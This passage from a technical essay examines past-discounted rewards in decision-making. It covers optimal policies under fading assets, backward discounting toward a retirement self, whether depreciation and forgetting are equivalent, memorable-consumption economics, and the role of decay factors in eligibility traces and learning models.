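The reduction fails only when the square root applies to the accumulated total, because a reward's contribution then depends on what the agent already has. If the agent instead takes the square root of each reward on arrival and the result then fades, the reduction still works, with √r_k in place of r_k. In that case, the payoffs at μ = 1 are 4 and 4.24, in the same order as at μ = 0.

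This dependence also affects how the agent treats risk. Suppose it retains everything, expects no later rewards and chooses once between a certain 4 and an even chance of 9 or nothing. With no assets, the certain 4 gives √4 = 2 at every later evaluation, while the gamble averages 1.5. With assets of 100, the certain 4 gives about 10.20 and the gamble averages about 10.22. The agent should gamble if it is rich and take the certain reward if it is poor, even though the state, the actions and the rewards are the same.

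The old state therefore no longer contains enough information for the best decision, and A has to become part of it. If the agent enters state s with assets A from the previous step, the optimality equation is

V(s, A) = max over a of E[√A′ + βV(s′, A′)], where A′ = μA + r.

The agent can no longer ignore its existing stock, because the square root can't be separated into one term for the old stock and another for the new reward.

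In the enlarged model, the agent can again use a stationary policy, but it must depend on both s and A, and A can have too many possible values to handle exactly. If each reward is 0 or 1 and μ = 0.5, every reward history gives a different total, so A can take 2^n values after n steps, or over a million after 20. In practice a programmer has to round A to a limited set of levels. Ordinary Q-learning on the rewards alone is no longer a safe shortcut, because it cannot learn to gamble at one level of assets and not at another.

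### The lowest recurring level

An objective may also ignore most of the evaluations. Dohmen and Trivedi (2021) consider the limit inferior of A_n, the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Any finite initial stretch of rewards has no effect on this number because its influence eventually fades. High values of A_n have no effect either, as long as the low ones keep coming back.

In their example, a single player wants this level to be as low as possible. One might think of an opponent who tries to drag a politician's reputation down again and again. The player repeatedly chooses between two actions:

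- Action b gives −1 and returns to the choice.
- Action a gives −2, then 4, and returns to the choice.

Let μ = 0.5. If the player always chooses b, A_n settles at −2. If the player always chooses a, A_n ends up alternating between 0 and 4, so its lowest recurring level is 0. These are the only two stationary policies that do not randomise.

A player who uses the history can do better. They choose b until A_n is close to −2 and then choose a once. The old total halves to about −1, and adding the new −2 brings A_n down to about −3. The 4 that follows lifts A_n to about 2.5, but this doesn't hurt the player because peaks don't affect the objective. The player then goes back to b and repeats the cycle.

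How close each dip comes to −3 depends on how many times the player chooses b in between. For a player who repeats the same cycle forever, the update rule gives these levels:

| Choices of b before each a | Lowest recurring level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.71 |
| 2 | −2.40 |
| 3 | −2.71 |
| 5 | −2.93 |
| 10 | −2.998 |

A trace of the last 4 always remains, so no fixed number of repetitions reaches −3. Counting to five is enough for the player to get −2.93, but reaching −3 takes longer and longer runs of b, and so a count with no upper limit. Dohmen and Trivedi conclude that an optimal policy can require unbounded memory.

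Their argument holds for policies that do not randomise, but their claim that no randomised stationary policy can do better than −2 is wrong. They reason that its value must lie between those of the two fixed policies, which would be true if the player tossed a coin once and then always chose the same action. But a player can toss a fair coin at every choice. With probability 1, a run of ten b's followed by an a will then occur infinitely often, as will runs of a hundred or a thousand, so the lowest recurring level is −3. This policy is stationary, needs no memory and is optimal, so the example does not show that stationary policies fall short once the player may randomise.

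Dohmen and Trivedi also explain why a standard result does not guarantee a good stationary policy without randomisation. Hugo Gimbert proved that a single player needs neither memory nor randomisation if the objective meets two conditions. Its value must not depend on any finite beginning of the reward stream, and interleaving two streams must never give a higher value than the better of the two. The lowest recurring level of A_n fails the second condition. At μ = 0.1, the rewards 2, 1, 200, 100, repeated forever, have a lowest recurring level of 2.4, and so do 200, 100, 2, 1. Interleaving them can give 200, 2, 100, 1, repeated forever, which has a level of 11.2 because each small reward comes directly after a large one.

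Their remedy is a finite window: at each step, the agent counts only the current reward and the ℓ rewards before it, with the usual weights. Adding the last ℓ steps to the state turns the windowed sum into an ordinary reward that depends only on the current state and action. Finding the best recurring low of such a reward is a problem with known solutions. When players take turns, they have optimal policies that do not randomise and need memory that grows only in proportion to ℓ. With ℓ = 3 in the example, the player repeatedly chooses b three times and then a. The windowed sum dips to −2.875, while the full sum dips only to −2.71.

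The drawback is that the model becomes larger. Dohmen and Trivedi put the number of states on the order of 2^ℓ times the original, which is right if each step has two possible outcomes. With more outcomes, the number grows faster. A computer can solve one-player games in polynomial time if the window length is fixed, but their bound is exponential if the length is part of the input.

The window length needed depends on μ. Leaving out the older rewards changes the sum by at most μ^(ℓ+1) r_max/(1 − μ), where r_max is the largest reward in absolute size. With r_max = 4 and μ = 0.5, a window of 11 rewards keeps the error below 0.004. At μ = 0.98, the same accuracy takes 537 rewards and multiplies the number of states by 2^536, far more than any computer could handle, so the window is practical only when memory is short.

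### A later self who looks back

A 30-year-old saving for retirement may care both about the pleasures they will have at 70 and about how their life will look to them then. At 70, they will remember the years just before retirement better than their thirties, so caring about how they will see their life at that age gives them a reason to favour later consumption.

*Past and Future* (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2024) models a person whose well-being at each moment depends on current consumption and on the memory of past consumption. The person's overall utility combines their present well-being with the well-being they expect their future selves to have. The abstract lists present bias, saving, anticipated regret and career concerns as applications.

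Memory in this sense does not produce present bias without a further assumption, such as special weight on one later self. If well-being is a past-discounted sum of utilities, and the person discounts future well-being by powers of β over an endless life, the total is Dohmen and Trivedi's discounted sum, and μ does not affect choices. A finite life would make μ matter, but if the date of death is known, the weights are attached to fixed dates, so the person has no reason to change plans.

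The 2017 draft, *Backward Discounting*, has exactly this feature. In it, a person at date t discounts the future at one rate and the past at another. By itself, discounting the past would not change behaviour, because no decision can alter what has already happened. But the person also gives weight to the self at a later date T, such as retirement, who will look back on the years in between. The draft also allows some weight on every other future self, but a simpler version has only two selves. Let α be the weight on the current self and 1 − α the weight on the later one. With the past and future factors written as μ and β, the utility of consumption at a date s between t and T has weight

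d(t, s) = αβ^(s−t) + (1 − α)μ^(T−s).

The first term falls as s moves further from the present, and the second rises as s approaches T. After T, both selves discount forward, and the weight is

d(t, s) = [αβ^(T−t) + (1 − α)]β^(s−T).

The table shows these weights for a person of 30 with T = 70, α = 0.5 and a rate of 2 per cent a year in both directions, so that β = μ ≈ 0.98. The last column gives the rate at which the weight falls at that age. A negative rate means the person, at 30, cares more about the following year than about the year before it.

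| Age at consumption | Weight at age 30 | Rate of decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.725 | 0.76% |
| 40 | 0.684 | 0.39% |
| 50 | 0.670 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.684 | −0.39% |
| Just before 70 | 0.725 | −0.76% |
| Just after 70 | 0.725 | 2% |
| 80 | 0.593 | 2% |

The decline is fastest in the near future, as it is for a hyperbolic discounter. The discount rate is negative from age 50 until 70, when it jumps to the full 2 per cent. A hyperbola has neither the negative rates nor the jump. At 30, the person plans to make sacrifices in late middle age and enjoy the results just after retiring.

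The person may not keep to this plan. For example, they might choose between two benefits of 100 units of utility, one at age 60 and the other at 65. At 30, they value these at 68.4 and 70.1, so they plan to wait for the later one. At 60, the current self has moved forward 30 years but T has not changed, and the values are 90.9 and 90.5, so the person now prefers the earlier benefit. This reversal requires weight on both selves. The person sticks to the plan if α = 1, because the weights are exponential, or if α = 0, because they depend only on the calendar date.

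The person also becomes more patient about immediate choices as retirement approaches. The rate of decline from the present moment is 0.76 per cent at 30, 0.39 per cent at 50 and almost zero just before 70, but 2 per cent after 70. Under hyperbolic discounting, this rate would be the same at every age.

Negative discounting is the least secure of these predictions. Ray and colleagues show that it appears just before T if the person is young enough, but how young depends on α. At a rate of 2 per cent, the person must be more than 42 years from T if α = 0.7, and more than 110 years, which is longer than most lives, if α = 0.9. They also state in the draft that impatience about immediate choices always remains positive before T. With two selves and equal rates, this holds only if the current self has at least half the weight. At α = 0.3, a person close to retirement would rather have a benefit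 slightly later than now.

In the draft's model, if such a person does not expect to change their mind, they plan to consume a smaller share of their remaining wealth than a standard discounter would in every year before T. Unless the later self has a very large weight, the difference is largest in middle age. A person who foresees that they won't carry out this plan cannot leave the saving to their middle-aged self, so they differ most from the standard model at the start. In the draft's numerical example, T is 65, life ends at 80, the interest rate is 3 per cent and the discount rate is 1 per cent. With equal weight on both selves, a person with this foresight saves 47 per cent of current income at 30, against 34 per cent in the standard model. At 50, the figures are 23 and 16 per cent. The draft says that income stops at retirement, but its formulas give these numbers only if income continues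 until 80. If it stops at 65, the savings rates at 30 are about 55 and 44 per cent.

As evidence, Ray and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Glenn Harrison and colleagues, who estimated annual discount rates for people in Denmark:

| Group | Discount rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | 28.7% | 0.96 |
| 30 to 40 | 28.4% | 0.87 |
| 41 to 50 | 25.1% | 1.07 |
| Over 50 | 30.0% | 1.26 |
| Retired | 38.7% | 1.03 |

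The high discount rate among retired people fits the predicted jump. The evidence that people become more patient before retirement is weaker because it rests on a single age group. The two youngest groups hardly differ, and the rate is higher again among people over 50, though some of them may have retired.

The simple version, with equal forward and backward rates, also has trouble matching the size of the rates. A retired person in that version discounts at the basic rate, so the Danish figure would make both β and μ about 1/1.387, or 0.72. Twenty years before retirement, the later self's memory would reduce the weight on present consumption to 0.72^20, or about 0.001. Concern for that self would have almost no effect, so a person of that age should discount at nearly 39 per cent, not 25. The two-self model can come closer to the Danish figures only if people forget the past much more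 slowly than they discount the future.

A 2004 British study by Daniel Read and N. L. Read found a similar pattern, with the young and the old discounting more heavily than the middle-aged. Over short and medium delays, younger subjects discounted roughly hyperbolically and older ones exponentially. This matches the prediction that the conflict between the two selves ends at T. In surveys and experiments that Ray and colleagues cite, people also prefer sequences that improve over time, for example in pain relief or payments, to sequences that get worse.

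None of this evidence measures how much weight people give to a later self, and the U-shaped pattern has at least one other explanation. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a 2003 model by Peter Sozou and Robert Seymour produces the same pattern from an uncertain risk of death and a decline in fertility with age, without any role for memory.

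## Whether depreciation and forgetting are the same for the agent

Dohmen and Trivedi write only that "it can be argued" that depreciation and imperfect memory are "morally equivalent" from the agent's perspective. They seem to use "morally" in its mathematical sense, meaning "in essence", rather than its ethical one.

They start with the case μ = 0, where they explain the ordinary discounted payoff as that of an agent that remembers nothing. The formula does not depend on why value disappears, so they apply the same explanation to depreciation.

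### One number for two losses

Suppose that cars keep 0.9 of their value each day, and that the buyer's memory keeps 0.8 of whatever value is left. A car worth 10 on arrival is worth 8.1 two days later, but to the buyer it seems worth only 0.64 × 8.1 ≈ 5.2. This is the same as 10 × 0.72². The perceived stock therefore follows the rule

A_n = 0.72A_(n−1) + r_n.

A buyer with a perfect memory whose cars keep 0.72 of their value has the same stock at every step, and so does a buyer with a memory of 0.72 whose cars lose nothing. At β = 0.9, the best policy is worth about 115 to each of the three buyers. Any objective that depends only on the A_n gives the same result for all three, even if the process ends or the payoff is not proportional to the stock.

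In the endless discounted problem, behaviour does not reveal even the product of the two rates, the retention factor μ, because μ does not affect the agent's choices. With a known end date, behaviour can reveal something about μ. In the earlier choice between 10 at step 1 and 6 at step 3, where only the final value counts, the agent takes the 10 if μ is above about 0.77. An agent with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 waits for the 6, but with either loss alone it would take the 10. An observer who sees it wait learns that μ is below about 0.77, but not how much of the loss is forgetting. Impatience and mortality combine in the same way.

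The factor Dohmen and Trivedi derive for cars appeared earlier in a theory of memory. *Memorable Consumption* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2016) studies goods such as honeymoons, which people enjoy long after the event. If the utility of a memory is multiplied by ν each period as it fades, and the consumer discounts the future by δ, the memory's total value is 1/(1 − δν) times its initial utility. The paper derives this by changing the order of a double sum.

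The two rates multiply only if the agent remembers a share of what the asset is currently worth. An agent might instead benefit separately from the car and from the memory of buying it. If each is worth 1 at the start, their combined value after j steps is 0.9^j + 0.8^j, or 2, 1.7, 1.45 and so on. No single retention factor reproduces this sequence. With β = 0.9, every reward is multiplied by 5.26 + 3.57 = 8.83, so the best policy does not change, but a program would have to track the two stocks separately.

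### Where the two come apart

Suppose the dealership has to pay a bill of 5 on day 3 or close for good, and can raise money only by selling cars. The buyer can have a car worth 10 on day 1 or a car worth 6 on day 3. If cars lose half their value each day, the first car will sell for only 2.5 on day 3, so the buyer has to choose the second. If cars keep their value but the buyer's memory of that value halves each day, the first car still sells for 10, which pays the bill and leaves 5. If the buyer takes the first car, the perceived stock on day 3, before any sale, is 2.5 in both cases, but only depreciation leaves the dealership unable to pay the bill.

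Gilboa and colleagues use separate variables for these two roles. Their consumer enters each period with spendable wealth, Y, and a stock of memories, Υ. Wealth limits what the consumer can buy, while memories add to utility but don't affect the best plan from then on. Dohmen and Trivedi's assets work like the memories, although real cars on a lot would be part of spendable wealth.

Another difference is that a written record can make up for forgetting but not for depreciation. Suppose a buyer's cars keep 0.9 of their value each day and the buyer's memory keeps 0.8. A logbook with each car's current value would raise the combined retention factor from 0.72 to 0.9. At β = 0.9, this raises the total contribution of a reward of 1 from 2.84 to 5.26, so a buyer who cares about remembered value would give up as much as 46 per cent of every reward to have the logbook. A buyer with a perfect memory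 whose cars keep 0.72 of their value would behave identically until offered a logbook, but would give up nothing for it.

The forgetful buyer may not even need one. If they know that a car's remembered value is multiplied by 0.8 each day and that the car is two days old, they can divide the remembered value by 0.64 to recover the real one. No calculation can restore the value of a car that has depreciated. Forgetting at a known rate therefore reduces the agent's payoff only if the agent cares about the remembered value itself, rather than only using it to estimate the real one. Minardi and Savochkin (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, where they treat memory as a way for the past to contribute to present well-being and note that economists have traditionally studied it as a cognitive constraint.

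An agent may also be able to slow either loss, by maintaining a car or rehearsing a memory, and these can take different amounts of effort. The table shows how much a reward of 1 contributes in total at β = 0.9.

| | Memory keeps 0.8 | Memory keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cars keep 0.9 | 2.84 | 5.26 |
| Cars keep everything | 3.57 | 10 |

Suppose that preventing all depreciation of a car worth 1 has a total discounted cost of 1. With the imperfect memory, maintenance adds only 0.73, so it isn't worth the cost. With a perfect memory, it adds 4.74 and is worth the cost. A model with a single factor of 0.72 doesn't show that the value of maintenance depends on memory, and it gives no basis for choosing between maintenance and rehearsal. The factor 1/(1 − βμ) also differs between policies and no longer cancels out, because the agent now chooses how fast its assets fade.

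People seem to pay for rehearsal. Gilboa and colleagues observe that a substantial part of a wedding's cost goes on things like photography and keepsakes, which help the couple enjoy the wedding later. *On the welfare cost of consumption fluctuations in the presence of memorable goods* (Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite, 2020) cites a brain-imaging study by Megan Speer and colleagues in which participants gave up money to recall positive memories.

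The difference between depreciation and forgetting also matters to an owner who relies on the agent to manage the assets. In the endless discounted problem, the buyer's memory makes no difference to the owner, because remembered and real values rank policies in the same order. But suppose only the final value counts, and the buyer again chooses between 10 at step 1 and 6 at step 3. If the cars keep their value but the buyer's memory of it halves at each step, the 10 will seem worth 2.5 at the end. A buyer who maximises remembered value therefore waits for the 6, and the owner ends up with 6 instead of 10. If the cars themselves lose half their value at each step, waiting is right for the owner too, who gets 6 instead of 2.5. This does not contradict Dohmen and Trivedi, who limit their claim to the agent's perspective.

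### When the rate of loss varies

Dohmen and Trivedi leave open whether the results extend to depreciation rates that depend on the state. The answer depends partly on whether the rate is fixed when a reward arrives or can change afterwards. The calculations below are not from their paper.

If the state and action at the time of purchase fix the rate permanently, each reward has its own constant:

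R(s, a)/(1 − βμ(s, a)).

The agent again faces an ordinary discounted problem and has an optimal stationary policy, but it may be a different policy. Suppose cars from market 1 lose 2 per cent of their value a day and cars from market 2 lose 3 per cent. At β = 0.9, always using market 1 is worth about 321 and always using market 2 about 318, so the buyer should switch from market 2, which was better with equal rates, to market 1.

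Memories may also fade at different rates. Minardi and Savochkin cite evidence that bad experiences stay in the mind longer than good ones. Suppose an agent keeps 0.5 of a good experience from step to step and 0.9 of a bad one, again with β = 0.9. A gain of 2 then contributes 3.64 in total, and a loss of 1 contributes −5.26. An even chance of either has an expected reward of 0.5 but an expected payoff of about −0.81, so the agent turns it down.

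The problem is harder if later states or actions affect how the existing stock fades. Suppose that each day the buyer can either fetch a car worth 1, while the cars already on the lot lose half their value, or stay and look after the lot, so that those cars lose nothing. Fetching changes the stock from A to 0.5A + 1, while staying leaves it at A. A larger stock is always better for the future, so the buyer should fetch a car if A is below 2 and stay if it is above 2. A buyer who starts with a stock of 1 fetches a car every day, and one who starts with 10 never does. The best choice now depends on A, so the model has to include A in the state.

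Minardi and Savochkin allow for this kind of dependence in a special case of their theory, where the value of memories follows the rule

m_t = ψ(m_(t−1), c_t).

Here c_t is current consumption, and ψ can be any function that satisfies some technical conditions. Today's consumption can therefore change how much of the old stock survives. They show which preferences have this form but do not provide the planning and learning algorithms that Dohmen and Trivedi wanted to extend.

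If their rates vary, depreciation and forgetting are also less likely to combine into one constant number. How quickly a car loses value may depend on its mileage and storage, and how quickly a memory fades may depend on how often its owner thinks about it.

### Memories as a stock in economics

Minardi and Savochkin value a consumption stream f_0, f_1, f_2, … by the sum

V(f) = Σ β^t [u(f_t) + M(f_(t−1), …, f_0)].

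The function u is the direct utility of current consumption, and M is the utility of remembering earlier consumption, which is negative for bad memories. M can take many forms. If it is a sum of past utilities that fade by a factor μ, the bracket becomes the past-discounted sum A_n, and V is Dohmen and Trivedi's discounted objective.

Under the peak-end rule from psychology, people judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last moment and neglect its duration. If the two moments have equal weight, a short holiday with pleasures of 8 and 4 leaves a memory worth 6, and so does a longer one with pleasures of 8, 6, 5 and 4. With μ = 0.9, the past-discounted sums are 11.2 and 19.2 because they include every moment. Depreciation also applies to every item, so the value of four cars depends on all four, not just the best and the latest.

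Minardi and Savochkin derive the formula from seven axioms and prove that a person's preferences determine β exactly, and u and M up to a common scale. The preferences concern lotteries over lives of different lengths. Suppose someone has just returned from a holiday and can choose between two options:

- one more day of life for certain, on which nothing pleasant happens
- a two-thirds chance of one more day with a good dinner, and otherwise no extra day.

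The first option gives a full day of remembering the holiday. The second gives two-thirds of the combined value of remembering it and having the dinner. If the person is indifferent, the memory is worth twice as much as the dinner.

Choices of this kind reveal much more than choices in the endless discounted problem because they vary the end date, but they don't show that the delayed utility comes from memory. A car whose benefit each year is 0.9 times the previous year's would fit the formula just as well, with M measuring the benefit from cars bought earlier. Minardi and Savochkin argue that memories differ from durable goods because they may not decay at all and because telling a story can strengthen them. They also note that people don't usually regard weddings and restaurant meals as durable goods. These are good reasons to keep the categories separate, but they come from knowledge about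 the goods and about memory, not from the uniqueness theorem.

Hai and colleagues treat memories as a stock that loses a share δ_m of its value each period:

M_(t+1) = (1 − δ_m)M_t + max(C_t − N_t, 0).

M_t is now the stock of memories, C_t is spending on memorable goods, and N_t is a threshold, which in their simplest example is the previous period's spending. The factor 1 − δ_m has the same role as μ. They compare the stock to a stock of durable goods because it provides a continuing benefit and can substitute for current spending. But memories are added only when spending exceeds the threshold, whereas a car adds to a dealer's stock even if an identical car arrived the day before. A household that spends 5 every year adds nothing to its memories, because its spending never exceeds the previous year's. A household that alternates between 0 and 10 spends the same amount overall but adds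 10 every second year. The household also can't sell its memories, and they don't appear in its budget.

Hai and colleagues studied monthly spending records from 28,969 American households between 1980 and 2003. They classified goods such as holidays, entertainment, restaurant meals, clothing and jewellery as memorable. Over twelve months, 97.6 per cent of households had at least one month in which they spent more than 1.5 times their own average on these goods, compared with 44.6 per cent for ordinary non-durable goods. This is weak evidence that memory causes the uneven spending, because Hai and colleagues chose the memorable goods partly by looking for infrequent, uneven purchases. They also acknowledge that travel can have fixed costs, which are another reason to take one long trip instead of several short ones.

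The classification greatly affects the estimated harm from unstable incomes. If memorable goods are treated as ordinary ones, the welfare cost of the resulting fluctuations in household consumption is 20.4 per cent. It falls to 12.3 per cent when the model includes memories, because a household can enjoy a steady flow of memories even if it spends unevenly.

Minardi and Savochkin's savings model shows that memories and financial assets can have opposite effects on behaviour. Let c̄ be the amount a person would consume without memory effects, based on average income and the interest on savings. If income is steady, the person's best choice is

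c_t = c̄ + κ(c̄ − m),

where m is the stock of memories in units of consumption and κ depends on how strong and lasting the memory effects are. With κ = 0.2, a person with no memories consumes 20 per cent more than c̄. A person with m = 1.5c̄ consumes 10 per cent less. Additional savings raise c̄ and therefore consumption, whereas additional memories reduce it. Young people in this model save less than the standard theory predicts because they are building up memories instead. In Gilboa and colleagues' model, by contrast, the stock of memories has no effect on later choices because its utility is simply added to the rest. Here the benefit of additional memories diminishes.

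The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy used a different kind of stock in their 1988 theory of rational addiction. If S is the stock left by past consumption of an addictive good and c is current consumption, S changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS − h(D).

Here δ is the depreciation rate, D is the money the consumer spends on changing the stock, for example on treatment, and h(D) is the effect of that spending. If consumption c is constant and the spending has no effect, the stock settles at c/δ. Someone who consumes 10 a day ends up with a stock of 20 if δ is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.1. For a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the consumer worse off but increases the benefit of consuming more.

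Becker and Murphy use a single δ for both the physical and the mental effects of past consumption, much as Dohmen and Trivedi use μ for both kinds of loss. But Becker and Murphy keep the stock separate from the consumer's wealth. A smoker might pay to make the effects of past smoking disappear faster, but would not pay to make savings lose value faster.

Depreciation and forgetting give the agent the same objective if it cares only about perceived value, cannot change or correct for either loss, and can only hold its assets. They are still different things in the world, because depreciation lowers the assets' value to everyone, while forgetting lowers only the value the agent perceives.

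## The discount factor inside learning algorithms

Many learning programs keep fading records of visited states or old observations and use them to estimate values. These records only help the agent work out which policy is best, so the forgetting does not change the agent's objective. This differs from the past-discounted sum, where the fading total is itself the payoff.

### Eligibility traces

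Suppose an agent passes through a chain of three states and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the last one, which ends the episode. At β = 0.9, the reward is worth 1 from state 3, 0.9 from state 2 and 0.81 from state 1. The agent initially estimates every value as 0.

A program could store a whole episode and, when it ends, move each state's estimate towards the discounted reward that followed it. This is called the forward view because it looks ahead from each state. In the backward view, the program makes the same corrections during the episode using eligibility traces, which are numbers that record how recently and how often the agent has visited each state. Richard Sutton made these traces part of a general method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988, and his textbook with Andrew Barto contrasts the two views.

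At every step, all traces shrink by the factor βκ, and the trace of the current state then rises by 1. The trace parameter κ, usually written λ, lies between 0 and 1. The program also computes a prediction error,

δ_t = r_t + βV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

which compares the old estimate for the current state with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then changes the estimate of every state s by α × δ_t × (trace of s), where α is the learning rate.

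With κ = 1, the trace of state 1 in the chain is 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. The first two prediction errors are zero, and the third is 1 because the reward arrives unpredicted. The program therefore raises the three estimates by 0.81α, 0.9α and α, the same amounts as in the forward view.

β is literally a rate of memory decay in this calculation. The number 0.81 is both the value of the reward seen from state 1 and the part of state 1's trace that remains when the reward arrives, because the same two steps separate the visit from the reward in either direction.

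A smaller κ makes the trace fade faster than the reward's value does. The table gives the change in each estimate after the first episode, in multiples of α.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| κ = 0.5 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 1 |
| κ = 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With κ = 0, the reward's effect on the estimates moves back only one state per episode, so state 1's estimate first changes in the third episode. It still approaches 0.81. When the program keeps a separate estimate for each state and meets the usual conditions on learning rates and visits, every κ leads to the same values. κ therefore affects how the agent learns without changing the agent's objective.

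The choice of κ matters more when a program has too many states for a table and approximates their values. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that, for approximations linear in a set of features, the final error is at most (1 − βκ)/(1 − β) times the smallest error the features allow. At β = 0.9, this factor is 10 for κ = 0 and 1 for κ = 1. But with long traces, chance events in each episode affect the estimates more. In Sutton's 1988 experiments on a random walk, a κ of about 0.3 gave the lowest error after a small amount of data.

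### When the forward and backward views agree

Let G_t be the discounted sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the episode. If the estimates do not change during the episode, then

G_t − V(s_t) = δ_t + βδ_(t+1) + β²δ_(t+2) + …

because the term βV(s_(t+1)) in each prediction error cancels against −V(s_(t+1)) in the next. For κ below 1, the forward view replaces G_t with a mixture of shorter look-aheads. The n-step look-ahead adds up n rewards and then relies on the current estimate of the state it has reached. It has weight (1 − κ)κ^(n−1), and the full return G_t takes whatever weight is left when the episode ends. The correction then becomes

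δ_t + βκδ_(t+1) + (βκ)²δ_(t+2) + …

Using the trace adds up the same terms in a different order. The error δ_(t+j) occurs j steps after the visit at step t, when that visit's part of the trace has shrunk to (βκ)^j. The proof only regroups a double sum, as with fading assets.

The total changes over an episode are therefore equal if the program keeps its learning rate fixed during the episode and changes its estimates only at the end. If the estimates are stored in a table, the totals are also equal when the program updates at every step, provided that no state occurs twice in the episode, which is true of the chain.

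Suppose instead that the process stays in one state for two steps, gives a reward of 1 at each, and ends. With β = 0.9, κ = 1, α = 0.5 and an initial estimate of 0, updating only at the end raises the estimate to 1.45. Updating at each step raises it only to 0.975, because the second prediction error is computed from the estimate as changed by the first update. At α = 0.01 the two results are 0.0290 and 0.0288, so the gap almost vanishes for small learning rates. In 2014, Harm van Seijen and Sutton modified the trace so that step-by-step updates exactly match a forward view that uses only the data received so far.

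Programs that store a stretch of experience before they update have no need of a trace. One of them is PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, write out its standard calculation, which works back from the last stored step by the rule

Â_t = δ_t + βκÂ_(t+1).

Â_t estimates how much better the agent did than expected from step t on. Expanding the rule gives the weighted sum of errors above.

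### Averages that favour recent data

The learning rate α produces a second kind of forgetting. Suppose a program estimates some quantity from observations x_1, x_2, … and after each one moves its estimate a fixed part of the way towards it:

Q_n = Q_(n−1) + α(x_n − Q_(n−1)) = (1 − α)Q_(n−1) + αx_n.

Replacing Q_(n−1) with the same expression for the previous step, and so on back to the start, gives

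Q_n = (1 − α)^n Q_0 + Σ α(1 − α)^(n−i) x_i.

The observation x_i has weight α(1 − α)^(n−i). At α = 0.1, the newest observation has weight 0.1 and the one ten steps before it has weight 0.035. Apart from the contribution of the initial estimate Q_0, the current estimate is α times a past-discounted sum with μ = 1 − α. Dohmen and Trivedi call their asset values "exponential recency-weighted averages". If the program uses a learning rate of 1/n at the nth observation, every observation counts equally and the estimate is the ordinary average.

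Fading rewards multiply every policy's payoff in the infinite-horizon discounted problem by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same. Fading data do not scale the agent's estimates by a common factor. The estimates for two actions come from different observations, so giving less weight to old ones can raise one estimate and lower the other.

For the used-car buyer with β = 0.9, market 2 is the better choice as long as its cars are worth more than about 12.2. Suppose the buyer has bought 20 cars there, each worth 13, and then the value drops to 11 for good. An ordinary average falls below 12.2 only after 14 more purchases. With α = 0.2 and an estimate that starts at 13, the buyer switches to market 1 after three purchases.

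Forgetting makes the estimate less accurate if nothing has changed. Suppose the cars are still worth 13 on average and their values vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. With α = 0.2, the estimate never becomes more accurate than an ordinary average of nine cars, and its standard deviation settles at 1. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimate is below 12.2 about a fifth of the time, and the buyer then goes to the wrong market. The mistake can last, because a buyer who stops going to market 2 gets no new data about it.

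If α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a program's data and its future rewards both lose a tenth of their weight per step, but the two rates are independent. A programmer who expects the environment to change should raise α, but that expectation is no reason to change β.

### Experience-weighted attraction

Behavioural economists use similar weights to describe how people learn in games. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published a model called experience-weighted attraction. Each action has an attraction, a number that rises with the payoffs it has brought or would have brought, and players choose actions with higher attractions more often. Let π_t(a) be what action a paid in round t, or would have paid given what the other players did. The model first updates a count of experience, N, and then the attractions:

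- N_t = ρN_(t−1) + 1
- A_t(a) = [φN_(t−1)A_(t−1)(a) + w_t(a)π_t(a)]/N_t

The weight w_t(a) is 1 for the action the player chose and a constant ω between 0 and 1 for the others, so ω measures how much people learn from payoffs they missed. The decay factor is φ for old attractions and ρ for the count.

If ρ = 0 and N starts at 1, the count stays at 1 and the rule becomes A_t = φA_(t−1) + wπ_t, a past-discounted sum with φ in place of μ. If ρ = φ and ω = 1, the attraction is a recency-weighted average of the payoffs the action would have given. Camerer and Ho showed that these attractions match those of a player who forms beliefs about opponents from their past moves, giving recent moves more weight.

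Whether attractions are summed or averaged affects behaviour here, although it would not affect an agent that always takes the best action. In the usual version of the model, players choose each action with probability proportional to e^(cA), where c measures how sensitive they are to differences in attraction. Suppose two actions always pay 5 and 4, ω = 1 and c = 0.2. Averaging gives long-run attractions of 5 and 4 for any φ below 1, and the player picks the better action 55 per cent of the time. With summing, a longer memory makes the player pick the better action more often. The attractions are 10 and 8 at φ = 0.5, which gives 60 per cent, and 50 and 40 at φ = 0.9, which gives 88 per cent.

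Camerer and Ho fitted the model to data from three sets of experiments. They generally found φ between 0.8 and 1 and ω around 0.5, while ρ ranged from 0 to φ.

They say φ can reflect either forgetting or a deliberate choice to discount old experience because the environment is changing, for example because opponents are learning too. The formula is the same in both cases, so choices from one experiment cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, an experimenter could show players a complete list of earlier rounds. If φ reflects forgetting, the list should bring it closer to 1, whereas players who think old rounds are out of date have no reason to use them. In 2007, Ho, Camerer and Juin-Kuan Chong followed the second interpretation and let φ depend on how much opponents' latest moves differ from their earlier ones.

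### Why a planner may do better with a smaller β

A modeller can also use the forward discount factor to guard against a planner's mistakes. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the problem's discount factor, β, which is used to evaluate policies, from the factor the planner uses to find a policy, β_p. If the planner has a perfect model of the environment, the only benefit of setting β_p below β is to save computing time, and the resulting policy may be worse. If the model is estimated from limited data, a smaller β_p can lead to a better policy, even when the policy is evaluated with β.

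An agent's choice between two contracts shows why. Each contract pays its own unknown average amount per step forever, starting at the next step, but contract A also pays a bonus of 1 immediately. At β = 0.99, the later payments have a total weight of β/(1 − β) = 99, so contract B is better if its average payment exceeds A's by more than about 0.0101 per step.

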